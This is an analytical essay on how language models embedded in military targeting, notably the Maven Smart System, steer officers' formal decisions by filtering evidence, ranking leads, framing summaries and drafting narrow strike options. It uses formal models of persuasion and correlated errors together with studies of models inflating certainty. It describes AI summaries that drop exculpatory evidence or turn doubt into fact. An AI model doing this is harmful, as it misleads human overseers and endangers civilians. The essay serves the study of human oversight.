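# How language model summaries and rankings shape military targeting decisions that humans formally make

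## How targets are chosen and where language models come in

Military targeting is how armed forces decide what to attack, in what order and by what means. An authorised officer approves or rejects each target or strike, and that recorded act is the formal decision. Before a case reaches that officer, many people collect intelligence, pick out possible targets, check the evidence, write it up and draft a plan. In recent years armed forces have handed parts of this work to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, summarise, rank and draft.

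An officer still signs off on the target, but people dispute how much the earlier steps have settled by then. Upstream influence is any effect that selecting, ordering or describing what the officer sees has on the formal decision. It existed before computers, since no commander has ever read all the raw intelligence. The useful comparison is therefore between a staff with a language model and a staff without one. Armed forces publish very little that would allow that comparison directly, so most of the evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from other kinds of software.

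### From collection to assessment

The US joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), is public and divides targeting into a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives and guidance. Staffs develop and prioritise targets, then analyse which weapons or other capabilities would produce the effect the commander wants. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and the staff assesses the result, which may put the same target through the cycle again. The phases can overlap, and intelligence collection continues throughout because the people who develop targets keep asking for more images, intercepts and reports.

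Language models are relevant mainly to the second phase. Analysts start with a system, such as the enemy's air defences or fuel supply, break it into components and work down to single sites. They build an electronic target folder for each site. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* explained that the rules require the folder to cite its sources, so that a reader can check whether a building is an insurgent arms cache or a shop full of civilians. Somebody then nominates the target, which means proposing a person, object or place as a candidate for attack.

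Intelligence agencies then vet the target by checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind the nomination. Validation is a separate check on whether the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and military lawyers advise on it. Targets that pass go onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if the commander has limited how forces may attack them. A no-strike list holds places that forces must not attack. The staff uses the target lists to draw up one prioritised list for the coming cycle, which the commander or a delegate approves.

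The approver therefore receives a condensed product, in which each line on the list summarizes a folder that itself summarizes many reports. The Pentagon has long known that the quality of the final decision depends on this earlier work. In *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, Aftergood (2016) pointed to a warning, in bold type in the target development manual, that carelessness at this stage can do strategic harm to the United States and its allies.

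### Deliberate and dynamic targets

Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about in advance. Some have a fixed strike time. Others are "on call", meaning that forces have a plan ready and carry it out when the target appears where the commander expected it. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours. A dynamic target may already be on a list but not have been selected for this cycle, or it may be unexpected and on no list. The 2013 edition of *JP 3-60* divides dynamic targeting into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting and engaging.

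The same general standards of diligence apply to both, but the 2018 manual states that staffs may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike. A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), the instruction on target development, also provides for "expedited" vetting within a defined time.

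Where a machine-written text could do the most harm depends partly on whether the target is deliberate or dynamic. A deliberate target's folder may pass through many hands over months, which gives several people a chance to catch an error, but the error can also become accepted as each new reader copies from the last. With a dynamic target, fewer people read the text and they have less time to open the sources, so a short summary may be nearly all that the approver reads.

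### What a language model can do before approval

A decision-support system is software that collects, analyses or recommends but does not itself release a weapon. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of such a system: it takes in data of many kinds, generates information for each user, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, shares a common body of knowledge and connects to existing systems. Because the information is tailored to each user, two people using the same database may see rather different parts of it. In the paper's examples, an officer who directs artillery and missile fire for an army corps gets a list of likely threats, an order of priority and the units best able to engage, while a senior commander is shown unusual enemy behaviour, with suggestions for deterring it.

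Not all of this work requires a language model. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, concluded that the most direct military uses of these models were summarising and drafting. In their tests, Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4 Turbo, summarised a handbook and a mission report well. When they repeated one conversation on another day, its suggestions changed for no apparent reason. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so its skill is no guide to current systems, but armed forces still have to test for variation between runs.

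In an invented case, analysts hold a file of 34 items on a walled depot at the edge of a town. One item is a fourteen-month-old, second-hand account from an informant that a militia may have kept rocket motors there. Another is drone imagery of lorries arriving at night. A third is an eight-week-old municipal licence, in the local language, that names a flour distributor as the new tenant.

#### Filtering: the licence is left out

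Triage is the sorting of incoming reports or leads by priority, so that staff examine some first and others late or never. Suppose a language model filters the day's material for signs of militia weapons storage and drops a licence because it mentions neither militias nor weapons. The analyst opens a folder of 33 items, and nothing in it shows that the licence was left out.

Two measures describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the filter lets through. Precision is the share of the selected items that are relevant. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive and 40 of them are relevant. If the filter passes 100 reports, 30 of which are relevant, its recall is 30/40, or 75%, and its precision is 30/100, or 30%. Analysts complain about the irrelevant reports, so an engineer makes the filter stricter. It now passes 40 reports, 24 of which are relevant. Precision has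 doubled to 60%, but recall has fallen to 60%, and the filter now misses 16 relevant reports instead of 10.

The analysts will probably think the filter has improved. They can estimate its precision by counting the useless reports on their screens, but to estimate recall someone has to go through the discarded reports, which is the work the filter was meant to save. The losses also compound when one filter feeds another. If two filters each have 75% recall and miss reports independently, about 56% of the reports that matter get through both.

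A filter can drop a whole site in the same way. If the depot is never nominated, no officer rejects it, so there is no formal decision to review.

#### Ranking: the licence moves down

Now suppose the licence is included in the file, and the model ranks the items by relevance to weapons storage. It puts the informant's account first and the licence twenty-ninth. The vetting officer has ten minutes and reads only the top dozen items, so does not see the licence. An inspector who opened the file afterwards would find every item there, including the licence.

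Ranking also applies to the sites themselves. Analysts will work on the depot today if it is sixth on a list of 200 leads, but they may not reach it this week if it is 140th, which gives the militia, if there is one, time to move the motors. The person who receives the list sees the order but usually not which features raised a site's rank, how close the next site came, or how a differently worded question might change the list.

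#### Summaries, answers and drafts: the file gets new wording

Suppose an informant heard from a relative that a militia "may have" kept rocket motors at a depot the year before, and a language model summarizes this as "reporting indicates that the site stores rocket motors". The summary omits the doubt, the date, and the fact that the claim came from a single source who had not seen the motors himself. The person approving the target would have to read the original report to notice these omissions.

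The summary in this example has two separate problems: it loses facts and changes the tone. Strictly, a framing effect is a change in judgement caused by different wording or presentation of the same facts. "Lorries appeared on three of six nights" and "no lorries appeared on three of six nights" are both accurate, but an officer who reads the first may well feel differently about the depot from one who reads the second.

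A further risk is that the analyst's question shapes the model's answer. If she asks what weapons activity there has been at the depot, the answer will be about weapons activity. When she pastes it into the assessment, the next reader doesn't see the question. When the model drafts the whole assessment, the analyst edits it, and later readers cannot tell which sentences she checked against the sources and which she only found plausible.

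The same goes for a legal note, which sets out the expected military advantage, the likely harm to civilians and the precautions available. If the draft assumes that the depot is a weapons store, a lawyer can check the reasoning carefully and find nothing wrong with it, because the weak point is in the informant's report, two documents back.

#### Courses of action: the options narrow

A course of action is a drafted plan that a commander can choose, such as which unit strikes which target with which weapon. For the depot, the model drafts three: a guided bomb at night, artillery at dawn, and a drone strike on the lorries. The commander compares them and picks one. The model's options do not include watching the site for two more days, sending someone to ask about the tenant, or dropping the depot from the list.

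Human staffs also narrow the options deliberately. According to the student guide of the Joint Targeting School (2017), which trains US targeting staff, a staff usually develops no more than three courses of action, compares them against agreed criteria and recommends one. The guide describes the comparison as subjective and says not to turn it into an equation, because the priority is to explain to the commander why one plan is preferable. A commander can ask a staff officer what else the team considered and why they rejected it. A language model may never have generated the missing options, and if the commander asks it for reasons, it generates new text rather than recalling a discussion as the officer would.

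#### Errors by the person who approves

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. It can lead to commission errors, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, or omission errors, in which they miss something because the machine did not flag it. An officer makes a commission error by approving the strike because the summary calls the depot a weapons store, without reading the licence in the folder. It is an omission error if the officer never thinks about the tenant because nothing on the screen raised the question.

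A more sceptical officer might have done better if the licence was twenty-ninth in the folder. If the filter dropped it, a careful officer who read every page in front of her could still approve the strike, and it would be unfair to call that automation bias. Training people to distrust machines helps in the first case but does very little in the second.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, built by the data-analytics company Palantir, is the US military's main targeting and command software. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. A Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). NATO has its own version, and Janes reported that its applications include language models.

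The fullest public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It draws on public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, took in 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. Maven combines drone video, data from several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and written documents on one map. Before Maven, an analyst might have switched between disconnected systems and even collected printouts from terminals in different places. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" such systems.

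The system uses two kinds of AI. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video for objects such as vehicles, and the system marks each possible target with a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts are supposed to review and confirm the labels. Language models work mainly on text, but according to a former technology chief of the programme, they can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and look for patterns across time. Their summaries are harder to check than the yellow boxes, because the user has to find the reports behind a sentence instead of just looking at what is inside a box. The summary also doesn't show which reports the model passed over.

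In the Pentagon's public demonstrations an operator moves from detection to strike in one interface:

1. The operator selects a target that computer vision has detected.
2. The software shows the aircraft or other strike assets nearby, and a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks them.
3. The operator compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and picks one.
4. The operator orders the strike and watches the effects on the same surveillance feeds.

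CSIS does not describe the ranking algorithm as a language model, and it may well be a more conventional calculation. The sequence also has no separate step for vetting or legal review. This does not mean that US forces skip these checks, since the demonstration is meant to show the software and staffs can do both elsewhere. Still, the sequence gives some idea of how short the process looks to the operator of a system that helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran.

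The language-model tools come through another Palantir product, its Artificial Intelligence Platform. With Maven Threads, users can upload and analyse documents. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets users build and release language-model functions without writing code. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, detections from drone sensors went into Maven, and an AI agent then produced insights and recommended next steps. Another tool is a language-model library of the policies on sharing intelligence with allies.

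So all the functions in the depot example are plausible uses of these tools. On the legal side, CSIS mentions only disclosure policy, but according to at least one other public account, Maven also generates legal justifications for strikes under the law of war. It is much less clear how often targeting staffs use the tools for each purpose. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but its evidence for the gains concerns speed and staff numbers. It gives no figures for recall or for how often a summary changed the meaning of a report.

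Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude, the Anthropic language model that Maven then used, behaved more like a chatbot on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, in a statement that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, promised that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Both may be right, but neither remark covers influence earlier in the targeting process, which requires no connection to a weapon and leaves the final decision formally with humans.

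### Which language models Maven runs on in late 2026

Until early 2026, the language model involved was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Palantir offered Claude there from late 2024. The company later refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

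Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on September 10 that all the Maven work had left Anthropic "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven users were working with newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which they preferred, and with xAI's Grok, which they found faster. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, gave a longer list: xAI, OpenAI, Google and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He also said that the people who build AI applications choose the model themselves (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

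Two headquarters could therefore give the same depot file to Maven and get back summaries from different models, perhaps with the licence mentioned in only one. Customised models make this even harder for outsiders to follow. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* advertises that US agencies can train Nemotron on their own data and keep the result, so outsiders may never be able to test some versions.

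Sankar said that the change had no operational impact. An approving officer cannot tell from Michael's comparison, which covered speed and what users liked, whether the new models leave out the same things as the old one. Jeans and Stone reported in March that Maven also contained prompts and workflows its developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool, so the replacement affected more than the model. Accounts of language models in the opening weeks of the Iran war describe Claude and may not apply to the models that Maven's users have now.

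## Formal models of how preparing the options steers the choice

Outsiders can calculate how much Maven's summaries and rankings could change what officers approve under stated assumptions, though they cannot measure the actual effect. Economists and political scientists have long studied choices in which one party prepares the information or options and another decides. They did not have targeting in mind, and the numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of how any real system performs. Still, the calculations show which facts about a system matter most, and some results are hard to guess in advance.

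### What a reviewer can correct after a filter

Suppose 10,000 leads arrive in a month and 200 of them are real, meaning they point to a genuine military target. A language model filters the leads and passes 500 to a reviewer. It has 80% recall, so 160 of the 500 are real and 340 are false. The reviewer accepts 95% of the real leads and 10% of the false ones. She therefore approves 152 real leads and 34 false ones, and 82% of her approvals are correct.

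She has also rejected 314 of the 500 leads, or 63%, so an inspector could fairly conclude that she does not simply approve what she is given. But the filter discarded the other 9,500 leads before she saw them, including 40 real targets. She missed another 8, so the whole process missed 48, and she could not have recovered the 40 by being more careful. Those 40 make up about 0.4% of the discarded leads, so a random check of 500 discards would find only two on average.

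A filter can also miss items inside a target folder, and the missing item may be the one that shows a site to be harmless. That error can worry nearby civilians more than a missed military target. Suppose each folder should contain one such item, like the flour distributor's licence for the depot, and the filter has 80% recall for them. The filter will then leave the item out of about one folder in five, and the reviewer of that folder will not see it.

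### When the reviewer and the filter make the same mistakes

The 10% figure assumes that the reviewer judges each lead on separate evidence. If she instead relies on summaries by the same language model, which repeat the misreadings that got the false leads through the filter, she might accept half of the false leads she sees. She would then approve 170 false leads along with the 152 real ones. Precision would fall to 47%, although she would still reject more than a third of the leads she reviews.

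Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two checkers accept false claims, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the better checker errs only where the other does, 5% get past both, ten times as many. A correlation of 0.25 between their errors gives about 2.1%.

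In the example with the leads, the filter passes 340 of the 9,800 false leads, or 3.5%. Suppose the reviewer would still accept 10% of all 9,800 if she saw them. A correlation of about 0.25 between her errors and the filter's then raises the number of false approvals from 34 to 170. Her overall error rate is the same, but more of her errors fall on the leads that the filter sends her.

Language models do share errors to about this degree. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open-weight models judge whether simple claims were true, and measured a correlation of 0.25 between their text answers. A person may share far fewer errors with the filter if they read the original reports, and more if they read only its summaries. There seems to be no public figure for how strongly targeting staffs' errors correlate with a filter's.

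Having a second company's language model check the first, which the Pentagon could do with its current range of suppliers, may not solve this, because the two models may make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

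Gorbett and colleagues also tested pairs from different model families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. In the formula, the share depends on the error rates as well as the correlation, so a more independent checker that makes more mistakes may be no improvement.

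Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. For k judges with average correlation r, the number of effectively independent votes is k/(1 + (k − 1)r), which is about 2.2 for nine judges and a correlation of 0.39. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

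Kohli estimated that only a small part of this overlap came from items that are hard for everyone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports shared errors even between language models and another type of AI judge, but does not establish whether common training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human graders caused them. All these tests used tasks far removed from intelligence work, and many of the models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to Maven. Still, a note in a target folder that three language models agree is probably weaker evidence than three independent checks.

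### A menu that leaves out waiting

If someone else writes the list of options, a commander who has all the facts can still end up far from the choice he would have made himself. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses local referendums in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If the voters reject it, a fallback takes effect, such as last year's budget or no spending. The voters accept any proposal they like at least as much as the fallback, so officials who want a large budget can propose the largest one that still passes.

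Suppose the options for the depot lie on a scale of force from 0 to 10, where 0, the fallback, means dropping the depot from the list. The commander's ideal is 3, which might mean watching for two days and then stopping a lorry at a checkpoint. He judges options only by their distance from 3, so he will accept any proposal up to 6, which is as far from 3 as 0 is. A drafter who favours force can therefore get twice the force the commander wanted. In general, if the commander's ideal is x and the fallback is q, with q below x, the highest proposal he will accept is 2x − q.

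The commander will therefore accept a higher option when the fallback is worse for him. If surveillance continues automatically whenever he rejects a strike, the fallback might be 2, and he will accept nothing above 4. If he thinks rejecting the strike would let the militia fire its rockets, the fallback might be −2, and he will accept anything up to 8. Romer and Rosenthal used the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for the new one, and if it is bad enough, they will approve a sum that all of them consider too high.

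Offering several options does not solve the problem if they all lie on the same side of the commander's preferred point. Suppose the language model drafts a drone strike on the lorries at 5.5, artillery at 8 and a guided bomb at 9. The commander chooses the drone strike because 5.5 is closer to his preferred 3 than 0 is. If someone adds "watch for two more days" at 2, he chooses that instead. He reasons correctly both times, so automation bias explains neither choice. In the first case, the records would show that he considered three alternatives.

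In the original model, the official deliberately picks the most extreme proposal that will pass. Romer and Rosenthal note that this official may be sincere, like a school superintendent who believes in education. A language model that is asked for strike options and returns only strikes can narrow the menu without any motive. But there is no particular reason to expect its options to fall exactly at the commander's limit, so the 6 in this example is a worst case.

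The model also assumes that the chooser cannot ask for another proposal. This is more realistic for dynamic targeting, where the lorry may be gone in ten minutes, than for deliberate targeting, where a commander with several weeks can ask the staff for more options. The model further assumes that the law sets the fallback and that the voters know what it is. In targeting, the draft that lists the options may also describe what will happen if the commander waits. An exaggerated warning can make a fallback of 0 look like −2, which raises the limit from 6 to 8. In that case, the original model probably understates the influence of whoever prepares the draft.

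In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) himself cautioned that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) dropped one restriction by letting the person who sets the agenda make a series of proposals, and she then got her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback was. Their result concerns legislatures, where different majorities can approve successive steps. A single commander with stable preferences who keeps asking for new options would accept one only if he preferred it to what he already had. The result might be more relevant to a target that passes through several offices with different priorities.

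### How selective reporting sways a rational officer

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether someone can sway a perfectly rational person just by choosing what information to produce, even if that person knows exactly what is going on. Their example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation and must report its result honestly to a judge. The same example can be applied to military targeting, with suspected depots in place of defendants.

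Suppose there are 100 depots and 30 of them hold weapons. An officer approves a strike if the probability of weapons is at least 50%. Without any reports, each depot has a 30% chance of holding weapons, so she approves no strikes. With complete information, she approves strikes on the 30 weapons stores. Suppose instead that the reporting system marks all 30 weapons stores as "weapons", but also marks 30 of the 70 ordinary depots that way, perhaps because it leaves out evidence of civilian use. It marks the other 40 as "clear". The officer knows this rule, so when she sees "weapons", she correctly calculates a probability of 30/60, or 50%, and approves the strike. She approves 60 strikes, half of them on ordinary depots.

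No reporting rule can get more than 60 approvals from this officer. Call the prior probability p, the approval threshold t and the share of depots she approves a. At least a fraction t of the approved depots must hold weapons, or she would not have approved them. The approved weapons stores therefore make up at least t × a of all depots. Since only a share p of all depots are weapons stores, t × a cannot be larger than p, which means that

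a ≤ p/t

With a prior of 30% and a threshold of 50%, the ceiling is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If the officer requires 90% certainty, it drops to 0.3/0.9, or 33%. At that ceiling she still approves all 30 weapons stores, but only about 3 ordinary depots instead of 30. A strict standard therefore gives a lot of protection in this model, if the officer can work out the true probability.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender fixes the reporting rule in advance and then reports the result truthfully. They argue that this is less restrictive than it looks, partly because letting the sender conceal findings would not change the outcomes, as long as the receiver can verify whatever the sender does report. They also show that their result is an upper bound on what the sender could gain in other communication games, including ones without this commitment. Software fits the assumption fairly well, since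 the same model with the same instructions processes every case, apart from some variation between runs. Whether the officer knows the rule is much more doubtful. She would have to know how often the system mislabels an ordinary depot as a weapons store, and after a change of model even its developers might have to measure that again.

The ceiling no longer holds if the officer lacks this knowledge. Suppose she requires 90% certainty and believes that the system marks every weapons store and only 3% of ordinary depots as "weapons". She calculates that a marked depot has a 93% chance of being a weapons store. But the system actually marks half of the ordinary depots, so it marks 30 weapons stores and 35 ordinary depots, and the true probability is 46%. She approves all 65, about twice the ceiling of 33, because she believes each one meets her 90% standard.

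Experiments suggest that people often fail to correct for how the information they see was selected. Enke, in *What You See Is All There Is*, found that a substantial fraction of participants treated the information in front of them as if it were representative. *Complexity, Mental Frames, and Neglect* offers the explanation that people who are busy enough with the visible part of a problem do not notice that something may be missing. This fits the situation of an officer reading a thick folder fairly well, though the participants were solving abstract estimation tasks.

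An officer may also know that some reports are unreliable but not which ones. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a firm that reads a central bank's report without knowing whether a political leader dictated it. Officers face a similar problem if analysts wrote some summaries, a language model wrote others, and nobody labelled them. A rational reader would have to discount all of them somewhat, including the reliable ones.

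The ceiling can also fail when a report is repeated. Suppose the depot has a 30% chance of holding weapons, and an informant's report is twice as likely if it does. The report raises the probability to 46%, still below a 50% threshold for approval. If the same report then appears in a summary, an assessment and a legal note, an officer who mistakes these for three independent reports puts the probability at 77% and approves.

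In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin calculate how often a sender can mislead someone who wrongly treats correlated signals as independent. In one example, the receiver starts 50% certain of a claim and must become two-thirds certain to be persuaded. The sender succeeds a third of the time with one signal, two-thirds of the time with ten, and almost always with enough signals. The paper calls this a worst case, because the sender arranges the signals very precisely and the receiver suspects nothing. Copying one claim into several documents is simpler, but it still leads the officer in the depot example to approve a strike that she should have rejected.

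### Whether persuasion requires a persuader

A theory of persuasion can apply to a language model that summarises a folder, even though the model, unlike a prosecutor who wants convictions, presumably has no wish to get the strike approved. The derivation of p/t uses only counts of depots, so the result doesn't depend on what the sender wants. Any system that regularly leaves out one kind of evidence changes the mix of cases that the officer sees, whether the cause is its training, the analyst's question or a badly written prompt. Tests can show whether language models have such patterns, and in which direction.

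*Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) distinguishes between literal and metaphorical designers. A literal designer chooses the information to serve her own interests. A metaphorical designer is one the analyst imagines in order to find the most extreme result that any pattern of information could produce. Bergemann and Morris add that the designer does not have to know the truth. A doctor can choose a test without knowing whether the patient is ill, and a language model can similarly affect the officer's decision without knowing what is in the depot.

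The objection is stronger when it comes to the size of the effect. Without a persuader, there is little reason to expect approvals to come close to the ceiling of 60. Suppose a summariser labels 80% of weapons stores and 20% of ordinary depots as "weapons". The officer then approves 38 sites, of which 24 are weapons stores and 14 are ordinary depots. If the summariser instead mislabels 40% of ordinary depots, it flags 52 sites, but only 46% of them hold weapons. An officer who knows this and needs at least a 50% chance that a site holds weapons approves none of them, while an officer who trusts the label approves all 52. Accidental bias may therefore do the most damage when the officer does not understand it.

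Bergemann and Morris also show that a designer has less influence over people who have information of their own. In the example with 60 approvals, suppose the officer has separate imagery that rules out 50 of the 70 ordinary depots as targets. She can then approve at most 20 ordinary depots by mistake, so total approvals cannot exceed 50. Imagery that reaches her only through the same summary does not limit the summary's influence.

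### When a filter improves the decision

The calculations so far have mostly shown what can go wrong, but some selection is unavoidable because nobody can read 10,000 leads properly. The table compares four ways of choosing the 500 leads that the reviewer has time to read. In every row she accepts 95% of the real leads. She also accepts 10% of the false ones, except in the last row, where she relies on the faulty summaries and accepts half.

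| How the 500 leads reach the reviewer | Real leads approved | False leads approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9.5 | 49 | 16% |
| Staff's own triage, 50% recall | 95 | 40 | 70% |
| Language model, 80% recall, separate evidence | 152 | 34 | 82% |
| Language model, 80% recall, same faulty summaries | 152 | 170 | 47% |

When the reviewer has separate evidence, she approves more real targets and fewer false ones after the language model's triage than after the staff's. When she relies on the faulty summaries, she approves 57 more real targets than she would after the staff's triage, but also 130 more false ones. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how bad a false approval is. If later vetting catches most false approvals, the main harm may be wasted work, but if the next step is a strike, the trade is very hard to defend.

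*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) studies a similar trade-off in a more general setting. An algorithm ranks items and shows the top few to a person, who picks one. Both rank the items with random errors, and the probability of any ranking falls exponentially with the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order. If the two are equally accurate and err independently, a shortlist of two always gives a better chance of picking the best item than either has alone.

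The gain from combining a person with an algorithm can be modest. With three items and the model's accuracy parameter set to 1 for both, each alone picks the best item about 67% of the time, and together they pick it 69% of the time. If the person instead treats the algorithm's order as the truth and adds only random errors to it, the figure drops to 55%, which is worse than the algorithm alone. Donahue and colleagues proved that full anchoring of this kind always makes the result worse, whatever the length of the shortlist. With weaker anchoring, some of the benefit can remain, especially if the list is short.

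They also found that in the three-item case, the benefit largely disappears once the algorithm is even slightly more accurate than the person. Given how quickly language models have progressed, this casts doubt on the idea that having a human make the final choice always improves the result. But their model measures only how often the person and algorithm together pick the best item. It leaves out the commander's role in preventing rare, disastrous mistakes and answering for the decision.

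A summary can also help on average and still harm some decisions. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects by comparing what a person achieves without the AI's information, what a perfectly rational person would achieve with it, and what real people achieve with it. The difference between the last two is the value lost because of how the information is worded.

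The paper also reports an experiment in which 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from a medical licensing exam, read an AI analysis and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in 2.81% of cases on average across the models, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The experiment could not fully separate the effect of wording from that of content. Some switches followed analyses that reached the wrong answer, but participants who had started with the right answer dropped it in 5.6% of the cases where the AI's answer was correct.

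## Tests of what language models change when they summarise, rank and draft

Researchers can check whether a language model regularly leaves out one kind of evidence, or prefers one kind of wording, by comparing its summaries with the original texts. They do not need access to any military system to do this. There seem to be no published tests on real target folders, so the evidence comes from news stories, research papers, medical records and collections of opinions. Radiology reports are probably the nearest match, because a specialist describes an image in careful terms and somebody else acts on the description.

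### Tone and emphasis

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. They used another model to label each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and counted any difference between the two labels as a change of framing. The labels differed in 21.86% of cases, averaged over the models and both collections.

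For the news interviews alone, the rate ranged from 22% to 26%. About four in five shifts were between neutral and negative, and the models turned negative sources into neutral summaries somewhat more often than the reverse. The measure cannot distinguish a summary that reworded the facts from one that left some out, and it does not show whether readers would have decided differently.

Alessa and colleagues also split each source into thirds and scored how close in meaning each third was to the summary. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. Writers often put the main point first, so part of this may be good summarising. But in a file sorted by date, the oldest item comes first, which for the depot could be the informant's fourteen-month-old account.

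All four models were small or already old in 2025, as were many of the 27 systems in the FIFO benchmark. For *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) built the benchmark from 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They counted a summary as framed if it pushed the reader towards one interpretation by emphasis, omission, loaded wording or assigning blame. In one example, the human summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while the system's summary described a growing scandal.

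Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, and experts labelled 320 of the summaries as a check. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" votes and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries the models had voted unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two rates to correct the totals. If the models call 400 of 1,000 summaries framed, the corrected estimate is 400 × 0.778 + 600 × 0.163, or about 409.

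Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed more than the human writers did. But the human writers framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of health and science stories, so a staff without a language model would hardly be neutral either. Models trained further on this collection of summaries framed less than their base versions, by 8 to 19 percentage points. An armed force that trained a model on its own carefully written summaries might see a similar reduction.

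### Lost doubt

In the depot example, "may have kept rocket motors" became a plain statement that the site stores them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a statement. They asked five models to paraphrase or rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, and had a sixth model judge which version sounded more certain. The level of certainty changed in 24% to 38% of cases when the models paraphrased the radiology sentences, and in 44% to 75% when they rewrote the scientific findings as newspaper copy.

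Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One exception was Llama 3.3, which lowered it more often in the radiology sentences. Human-written news versions of the same findings changed the certainty in about 24% of cases, although this was not a controlled comparison.

In the medical text, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase, and of 40% after five rounds of paraphrasing its own output. An informant's report that passes through a summary, an assessment, a strike proposal and a legal note is rewritten nearly as many times, though people may correct some of the changes along the way.

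When the models rewrote whole radiology reports, certainty changed much less often, in only 2% to 5% of the sentences that Belem and colleagues could match with the original, perhaps because most sentences in a full report express no doubt. Belem and colleagues did not check this second measure against human judgement as thoroughly as the first. People also disagree a good deal about which of two sentences is more certain, so small differences between models mean little.

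In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three language models summarise 1,200 clinical documents as handover notes for other clinicians. The documents contained 9,184 findings marked as certain or doubtful, such as "possible pneumonia" or "no evidence of" a condition. The notes mentioned 50% to 55% of these findings. Of the findings mentioned, fewer than half kept their original level of certainty, and roughly two in five were stated as plain fact.

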